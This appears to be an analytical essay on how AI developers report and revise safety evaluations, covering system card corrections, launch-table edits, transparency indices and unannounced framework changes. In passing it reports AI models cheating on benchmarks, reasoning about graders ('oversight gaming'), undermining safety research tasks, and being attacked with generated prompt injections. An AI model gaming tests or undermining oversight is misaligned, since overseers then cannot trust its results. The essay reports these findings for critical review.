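Most of the developers' evidence lacks a control group. An expert who says that a model saved weeks of work has to imagine how the work would have gone without it, whereas a controlled trial measures this. This trial also measured what people achieved in the lab, where a confident but wrong protocol fails. Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5 did use a control group and found a significant benefit, but it compared only seven chemists who had the model with three who did not, and their plans were not tested in the lab.

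The null result does not prove that AI gives novices no help. The percentages correspond to 4 out of 77 people in the AI group and 5 out of 76 in the internet group. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin.

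The trial's age also limits what it can show. The novices used models from mid-2025. When the results appeared, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 followed four months later. The trial remains good evidence that high scores on biology tests did not translate directly into laboratory success for beginners in 2025, but it can't show whether the same is true of 2026 models. It also applies mainly to CB-1, which concerns people with basic training and known weapons, and hardly at all to the expert teams in CB-2.

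### Can anyone outside check a judgement?

The obvious criticism is that a developer with a product to launch is judging its own work on evidence that others can't see. Anthropic itself called such assessments "difficult and subjective" in the card for Opus 4.6. A fixed test at least prevents the developer from changing its standard to suit the model. The reply is that a fixed test provides no information if every model passes it, and continuing to rely on it would only make the conclusion look more precise than it is.

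The reply is right about saturated tests, and the developers' scores were always harder to check than the criticism implies. The fault in Anthropic's training-speed test affected every published result from Opus 4 onwards, and only Anthropic could have found it, because the test was private. Readers could have spotted one error, because the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a speedup of 16.53×, identical to the figure for Opus 4.5. Anthropic later corrected it to 22.33×.

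But the criticism is right that judgement needs more support than it now gets. Anthropic has named a fairly clear criterion, a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but withheld most of the measurements that would show how close it is. It could publish them after a delay, or as a range, without revealing much to competitors. It could also have its staff rate human and AI work without knowing which is which, to provide the comparison missing for the 886 uses. METR evaluated Mythos 5 externally and reached a similar conclusion, but its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

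A developer can also rely less on this judgement by applying protections before it is sure that a model needs them. Anthropic does this for CB-1, and it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the AI research threshold. It also blocked advanced biology in Fable 5 despite its verdict on CB-2. Outsiders can then test the protections, which is easier than determining what the model could do without them. This approach fails if someone steals the model's weights, because the classifiers are separate from them. Anthropic kept its existing security standard for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model.

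## System cards and score tables after publication: corrections, additions and gaps

Developers sometimes correct an old result in a new system card, as Anthropic did with its training-speed test, but they also edit published cards. A card is a web page or PDF that the developer can replace without changing the title or cover date. Anthropic and OpenAI both put a dated changelog at the front of recent cards. The entries range from spelling fixes to the correction of a false statement about training data. Most of the corrected scores changed by less than a point. Errors that could mislead a reader were more often in the explanations of how scores were produced.

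### Corrected numbers

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and had revised four scores in it by 6 March.

| Test | First score | Corrected score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 70.7% | 70.6% | wrong figure in the card |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 more cases of cheating found |
| BrowseComp, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 more unintended solutions, marked wrong |
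| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 unintended solutions, re-run, 8 still correct |

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. A model can also get the right answer by finding a page that reveals it, which defeats the purpose of the test. After improving the software it uses to detect such cases, Anthropic checked results it had already published.

Both scores fell by three questions. BrowseComp has 1,266, so each is worth about 0.08 points. When one copy of the model worked alone, the software flagged three more solutions, and Anthropic marked them wrong. When several copies worked together, the software flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the answers and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got eight right.

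The changelog contains no explanation for the different treatment, but the size of the penalty is probably the reason. Marking a solution wrong is harsh, because the model might have found the answer without the leak. For three questions, this lowers the score by at most 0.24 points, which hardly justifies a new run. For 11 questions, it would have lowered the score by 0.87 points, and the re-run suggests that most of that penalty would have been undeserved.

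The corrected single-agent and multi-agent BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable. The multi-agent setup leads by 2.8 points in the corrected card, but it would lead by only 2.2 points if Anthropic had marked all 11 solutions wrong. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent setting, so other points on the card's plot of scores against the amount of computation may still include leaked answers.

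OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a less informative correction. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. The changelog entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so a reader would need an earlier copy of the card to see how much they changed.

Developers can also leave a doubtful score in place and explain it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. In a note under the table, OpenAI attributes the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. This preserves the original measurement, but the score is misleading without the note, and people who copy a table often omit the notes.

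The same card gives the average length of GPT-5.5's answers on HealthBench Professional as 3,893 characters in the text but 3,818 in the table. OpenAI's length adjustment turns the raw score of 57.2 into about 51.6 with the first figure and 51.9 with the second. The published adjusted score is 51.8, so the table is almost certainly right, allowing for rounding. The mistake is harmless, but developers should publish the formula and inputs along with the result so that readers can find errors like this one.

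### Corrected descriptions of method

The first version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, contained two errors about ARC-AGI-1, the earliest of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks. A chart showed the model's scores on the public test puzzles instead of the official semi-private ones. Anthropic also stated that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, when it had reshuffled the public training and test puzzles together and trained on the new split.

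Together, the two errors would have led a reader to think the chart showed results on unseen puzzles, although the training data had probably included some of them. On 24 November Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the chart with the semi-private scores, which came from puzzles it had not trained on.

Other corrections changed the reported conditions of a test but not the score. Six days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in its description of the multi-agent tests. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the results from the first version would have set the token budget too low and might have attributed a lower score to the model. Anthropic also corrected an effort level in the Fable 5 card two days after release.

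A third example is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which discusses red-teaming of the system that monitors the model's training. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the system. Evidence that one component resists attack is useful, but misbehaviour could still get past the monitoring by a route the testers never tried.

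Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos Preview within a day of publication. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that actually came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. The misattributed quotation was in a section of anecdotes about the model's character, where readers have no scores to check the examples against.

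An outside reader found two more apparent errors in that card. The forum post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* describes a chart labelled "Dishonesty rate" on which Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80.0%. The title and surrounding text suggest that the chart shows honesty. A chart of hallucination rates appears to have the same problem. The reader asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in the card's charts, and it flagged the honesty chart first. Anthropic could have run the same check before publication.

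### Additions and reworded conclusions

Developers also add tests to a card after release. Anthropic added a section on WebArena, which tests how well models use websites, to the Opus 4.5 card. OpenAI made a more important addition to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August 2026, 25 days after publication. The card already had results on known attacks, and OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent prompt injections and improve them by practising against other models.

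GPT-Red's attacks come in two forms. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those of the company running the service. In an indirect attack, malicious instructions reach the model through a tool. The attacker controls only one message in each case, so these results don't cover an attacker who can adapt over a long conversation.

OpenAI added GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 card, and a month later it had become the company's main internal test of prompt injection. Readers therefore had a published description of the test before it became the main one. For Astra's card, OpenAI dropped the two older tests because recent models had saturated them. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold.

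On 22 September, OpenAI also added results for two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests by then, so the appendix also includes new results for Astra. The card therefore has Astra results from both the old and new versions of some tests, and only those in the appendix can be compared fairly with the newer models' results.

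OpenAI's changes of 9 September affected what readers could conclude from the alignment results. The card's overview describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Six days after publication, OpenAI explained which of its tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well in new situations.

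OpenAI also added that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Even in the same setting, if a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). OpenAI told readers to consider the results together with the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model recognises tests. People who read the card during launch week did not have these substantial caveats.

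On the same day, OpenAI revised the card's section on metagaming, its term for Astra's reasoning about being graded or monitored. The new version distinguishes thinking about the grader from acting on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test, which OpenAI calls oversight gaming. OpenAI added examples of both and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The distinction is useful, but readers now need an old copy of the card to judge whether the chart was confusing or was removed because it was unflattering.

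Anthropic first wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it had promised sabotage risk reports for "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities, then narrowed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original promise. However, the autonomy risks section of the Opus 4.5 card limits the promise to models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. Even the corrected sentence is therefore slightly broader, which could matter for a model that is only a little more capable than Opus 4.5.

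### Edits to the launch table for Astra

Launch posts reach far more people than system cards, and OpenAI's post for Astra had no changelog. For *Fortune*, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies that an internet archive had saved. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. It said that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores. These are some of the figures that changed:

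| Figure | 2:23 p.m., 3 September | By 5:20 p.m. | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. Claude Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36 solved problems, then 32, then 34, so Astra's lead went from four problems to eight and then to six.

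OpenAI told *Fortune* that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. It attributed variation of a few percentage points to differences in the model version, the harness and the particular run. Variation of that size is normal for a score near 50%, but a drop of 2.2 points cuts a hallucination rate of 4.2% by about half. OpenAI has not published the number of questions in the test, but if there were more than about 460 independent questions, two runs of the same model would rarely differ by 2.2 points through chance alone.

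Noise is also an unlikely explanation because both hallucination rates later returned to exactly their original values. OpenAI more likely replaced one set of results with another and then restored the first. Noise in OpenAI's testing is even less likely to explain Fable 5.1's score, since Forlini reports that companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who had looked for details of the hallucination test, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that companies can do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9% in later versions of the post, an increase that is consistent with benchmaxxing but far too small to prove it.

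OpenAI states in the post that each score is the maximum at any effort level. This rule favours a model tested at many levels. If six levels are equally good and each result has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI called such adjustments normal and pointed out that ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9% with a powerful harness.

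Some edits went against OpenAI's interests. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. It also raised Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. OpenAI later considered restoring the old ExploitBench score because the new one came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

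The edits look more like poor coordination than a plan to make Astra look better. Different teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which leaves room for mistakes. OpenAI described the changes as fixes, but this is only partly convincing because it reversed several of them within about a day. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considered late changes normal and suggested that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Anthropic does this in its BrowseComp entry, but OpenAI did not in its launch post.

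### Models without a card of their own

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only Thinking. In the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and said they could find no public safety tests of it.

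They had noticed the gap after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking while evaluating another model. The run cost $6,000, and the score was surprisingly high. They looked for a system card to check the score against, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not have one either.

Commenters then pointed out that Pro is probably not a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the Pro version of GPT-5 as the Thinking model with a setting for parallel computation. In such a setup, the model works on a problem several times and the system selects or combines the results. OpenAI had called the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro and not repeated most of the tests on Pro. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post and apologised for missing this, but still recommended that a small independent team quickly test new systems after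 release.

OpenAI's reasoning works better for some risks than for others, because parallel attempts can make a model more capable but shouldn't make it much more willing to help with a harmful request. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time. That is an upper limit, because the system must also recognise the right answer. A dangerous-capability test of the Thinking model alone could still considerably underestimate Pro's capabilities.

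OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology because GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold. Nothing public shows whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. When o3-pro came out without its own system card, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that if a company skips a full assessment because it expects similar results, it should say so.

In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI states that the results generally serve as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that it tested Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially change the risk. This fills most of the gap in the documentation, though OpenAI still chooses which tests to repeat.

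### Late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google told the magazine on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", but had not published one a week later. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Google DeepMind published the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), later in April.

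Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and the model card's delay doesn't show otherwise. But people were already using the model while outsiders had no way to assess those tests. A card published weeks after launch can inform later decisions about a model, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt it at launch.

The delay was shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model on 5 February and published the promised sabotage risk report on 10 February. Until then, outsiders had the system card's judgement on the AI research threshold but not the report that was meant to make that judgement less important.

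A card published on time can still be incomplete on its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's architecture, training data and data processing. This avoids repetition, but anyone who archives only the newer card will not have that information.

### Gemini 4 Argon's two documents

Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety and security report. The card describes the model's training data and hardware, intended uses, known limitations and benchmark results, and summarises the safety findings. The report covers Google's safeguards and its tests for dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews developers' safety documents at length, welcomed the use of two separate documents.

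The report also contains three new assessments: how far AI has automated machine-learning research inside Google DeepMind, how likely Google's models are to escape human control, and how Argon tends to behave. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of its thresholds, including one for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks and one for a model's ability to evade human oversight.

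This split gives ordinary readers a document they might finish, but it also separates brief conclusions from the evidence behind them. For example, the card's statement that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds" means little to someone who doesn't know the thresholds.

Mowshowitz found that the long report did not always help, because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also criticised Google for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. For example, if Argon scored 80 on each of two tests, one older model scored 85 and 70, and the other scored 70 and 85, Google could show Argon winning both tests by leaving out the model that beat it on each. A table with all three models would prevent this and need only one more column.

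### What archives and dated copies can recover

Old versions of Anthropic's cards are easier to recover than those of a web page, because the company often publishes a revised PDF at a new address and leaves the old file online. The original Opus 4.6 card, which has no changelog, is still available, as are a later copy from February and the version of 6 March. The first version of the Mythos Preview risk update is also still online. Readers can compare such copies to check whether the changelog is complete. However, the copies are hard to find, since a search may lead to an old file with no indication that a newer one exists.

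Even a copy with a changelog may be out of date. One copy of the Mythos Preview card on Anthropic's site lists only the corrections of 8 April, while the private wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, by jc-aiwiki, mentions further corrections on 14 April. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore give both the cover date and the date of the latest changelog entry.

Readers depend on saved copies to see how a web page has changed. The Internet Archive had five copies of the Astra launch post from before 3:15 p.m. and another from 5:20 p.m. They showed which figures had changed but not exactly when, and they would not show a figure that changed and changed back between two copies. OpenAI also provides its GPT-5.5 card as a PDF, which readers can compare with the web page that OpenAI updated the day after release.

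ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, adds a digital fingerprint to each dated copy. The fingerprint is a code calculated from the file's contents, so changing even one character produces a different code. This makes changes easy to detect but doesn't show whether they matter. For example, the service detected a change in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card between July and August 2026 that affected only a list of other recent cards.

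Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has one column for the date on which Google published or updated each card. It lists Argon's card as updated on 13 October 2026 but doesn't describe the update, so a reader would have to compare copies of the card to find out whether Google had corrected a score or only a spelling mistake.

### Why a long changelog can be a good sign

The number of corrections in a changelog depends on how many errors a developer finds and discloses as well as how many it makes, so a longer changelog does not necessarily mean a more careless developer. A developer that makes 10 errors and discloses 8 will have a longer changelog than one that makes 30 and discloses 3, even though the second developer's card still contains 27 errors.

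Anthropic's corrections to Opus 4.6's scores are a sign of care in this sense, because the company looked for cheating in results it had already published and lowered its own scores by amounts that nobody outside would have noticed. The person who posted about the mislabelled Mythos Preview charts appreciated the detail in Anthropic's cards and did not want the company to reduce its errors by publishing less.

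The misattributed quotation and mislabelled charts still suggest that Anthropic checked a card of more than 200 pages too hastily, and its false statement about the ARC training data was a serious mistake no matter how quickly Anthropic corrected it. The kind of error and who found it are more informative than the number of changelog entries. A short changelog may also be incomplete, because developers choose what to list and have changed other documents, including safety frameworks, without announcing it.

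## Studies that compare developers' documents with one another and over time

Several groups of researchers have applied the same questions to documents from many developers, or followed one type of document through successive versions, because a single mislabelled chart or late card can't show how common such problems are. Their averages need to be read as carefully as benchmark averages, because the results can change with the choice of questions or companies.

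### The fall in the transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on how much information they disclose. ("Foundation model" is an academic term for a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude.) A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100, each a yes-or-no question about whether it has disclosed a particular piece of information. One indicator covers the computing power used in the final training run, and another covers whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers. The index measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company can earn the point for disclosing its carbon emissions however high they are.

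*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average transparency score of 40.69 for 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could then clarify or correct their entries, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

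The 17-point drop overstates the decline because the list of companies changed. In 2025 the index added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged only 21.5. Without them, the average would have been 49.2. A fairer comparison uses only companies that appear in both years. The 2024 scores for Amazon, Anthropic and Google below are calculated from their 2025 scores and the published changes.

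| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 52.9 | 47.1 | −5.8 |

AI21 Labs, the ninth company in both editions, also lost a few points. So only about a third of the 17-point fall happened at companies that stayed in the index. But the average for the five largest US developers in the table (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell 11 points, from 49.6 to 38.4, so the decline was steeper among the companies that matter most for frontier models. In places the paper gives lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28), but only the higher scores fit the published average.

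The indicators changed even more than the companies did. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The stricter indicators alone would lower the score of a company that disclosed as much as before. IBM and Writer still scored higher on the new list, but their results don't show how much the change lowered other companies' scores.

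The way the team gathered information also affects the scores. In 2024, all 14 companies filled in a report for the index, and many used it to release information they had never published. In 2025, only seven companies filled one in. The team compiled the other reports, including those for Anthropic and Mistral, from public sources, and these scored about half as high as the companies' own. Part of Mistral's drop may therefore come from not filling in the report. The model chosen for Mistral also changed, from one with downloadable weights to a closed one.

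Some losses of information are real whichever method is used. AI21 Labs stated the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power. Its GPT-4 card also described how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse and how OpenAI warned, suspended or banned users, while its o3 card has far less on enforcement. The evidence for a decline is strongest for OpenAI and Meta, which lost 14 and 29 points even though they filled in the report in both years. Anthropic's five-point drop could easily come from the new questions and the missing report.

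### Which subjects stay hidden

The index groups its indicators by subject. The table shows the share of indicators that three frontier developers each satisfied in some of these groups, along with the average for all 13 companies.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 60% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
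| Computing power, energy and water | 0% | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 31% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 37% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 69% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well above average on risks and safeguards, which their long system cards cover, but far below average on disclosing what went into their models. A developer can therefore have a low total score despite detailed safety documentation. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Google's own reasons included trade secrets and the risk that someone might tamper with the data. Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary for 27 indicators.

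IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources, which shows that a company can disclose all this information. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and the details of such a small model are probably worth much less to competitors than those of a frontier model. IBM's disclosure is therefore weak evidence against Google's argument about trade secrets.

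No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not check benchmark scores for contamination. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time of release.

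### Another checklist, another ranking

xAI shares last place in the transparency index, with 14 points out of 100. In Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, it is among the leaders, with about 80%. The two studies don't cover the same versions of xAI's model, Grok, which may explain some of the gap, but the choice of questions probably explains more. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the weight to safety tests and severe risks, and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. The transparency index weights all its indicators equally and devotes about a third of them to data, computing power and other resources. A company that publishes a refusal test but nothing about its training can therefore do well on one list and badly on the other.

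Mamirov and colleagues had software search the web for documentation of 50 models. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or omitted it. The whole process cost less than $3. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But language models tend to misread the same passages, and a vote can't correct an error that all three make.

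Wan and colleagues tested this kind of automation on six companies. On average, for each company, their AI agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators and found more than people had on 13. It was better at collecting scattered facts than at reading long documents closely. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. Automation is therefore reasonable for a first search, but the scores it produces are a poor basis for ranking companies.

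Inconsistent formats make developers' documents harder to compare. Mamirov and colleagues examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model.

### What readers can learn from a reported safety test

A model card can cover every subject on a checklist and still leave readers unable to interpret its test results. STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, addresses this problem for question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predate the standard, so the developers could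 not have followed it.

For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one card fully met 8, the cards only partly met another 8, and no card met the remaining 7. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

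| Detail | o3 | Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of error for the virology test | no | no | yes |
| Human experts' scores on the virology test | yes | yes | no |
| An example question from any test | no | no | no |
| Full details of prompts, tools and other settings | no | no | no |
| Which results would have changed the conclusion | no | no | no |

The virology test, which asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, shows how a missing explanation can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used its recommended version, in which a model must pick out all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been close to the point where it could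 no longer distinguish between the models. OpenAI stated which format it used, but a reader could not have known that the format might hide a difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the system card came out.

Google's model card compares Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. With these scores added, the results suggest expert-level knowledge rather than just steady improvement. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so the comparison makes the model look better than it should. Baselines borrowed from other publications can therefore also mislead readers.

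A lack of example questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic's card gives results on 33 questions about biological weapons, and a reader can't tell whether these require recalling a fact or planning a procedure. Publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed would help without giving away the test. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the full details of their test settings to an independent body, which could confirm publicly that the testing was sound.

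All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were grading the cards against their own idea of good reporting. They also graded only three cards, chosen partly because these were among the most detailed of their time. The first version of the standard leaves out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 a year later depended largely on such evidence, so a card could now meet every criterion and still contain little detail about the evidence that decided the developer's judgement. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were generally becoming more detailed. This is compatible with the lower transparency scores, since a developer can write more about safety tests and less about data.

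Emphasis is harder to assess with a checklist. Simula compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its main criticism was that Anthropic published several declines but played them down beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling users at risk of self-harm.

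The criticism is reasonable, because many readers see only the summary of a card that runs to hundreds of pages. But no one can judge how prominent the ratio should have been without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers this an industry-wide problem.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced work without notifying the user. This is probably the measure against building competing systems, which Anthropic replaced two days after release. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards contained, but still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google.

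### How often a changed promise goes unannounced

Safety frameworks contain promises about future models, so a quiet change in one can matter more than a wrong score. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the published frameworks of 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. Zhu traced 710 commitments, defined as statements in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether it "must" or only "may" do it. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

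Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post. A change is "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or its general type, but not how it changed. Otherwise it is "silent". This gives two rates:

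strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework. It announced 14, partly announced 10 and did not mention 3. The rate of unannounced changes is 48% (13 of 27) under the strict count, which includes partly announced changes, and 11% (3 of 27) under the lenient count, which excludes them. This was the best result among the eight revisions for which a developer published some account of the changes, in prose or as a list.

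| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
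| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

These totals leave out xAI, which made 88 material changes in four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu treats the rate as undefined in such cases, but for a reader, no changelog is at least as bad as one that omits everything. Counting xAI's changes as silent raises the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

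Counting each commitment separately, by contrast, raises the rates. If a changelog has one vague line about a section with ten altered commitments, all ten count against the developer. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The commitment-level rates are more useful to someone who relies on a particular promise, and the section-level rates to someone deciding which parts of the document to reread.

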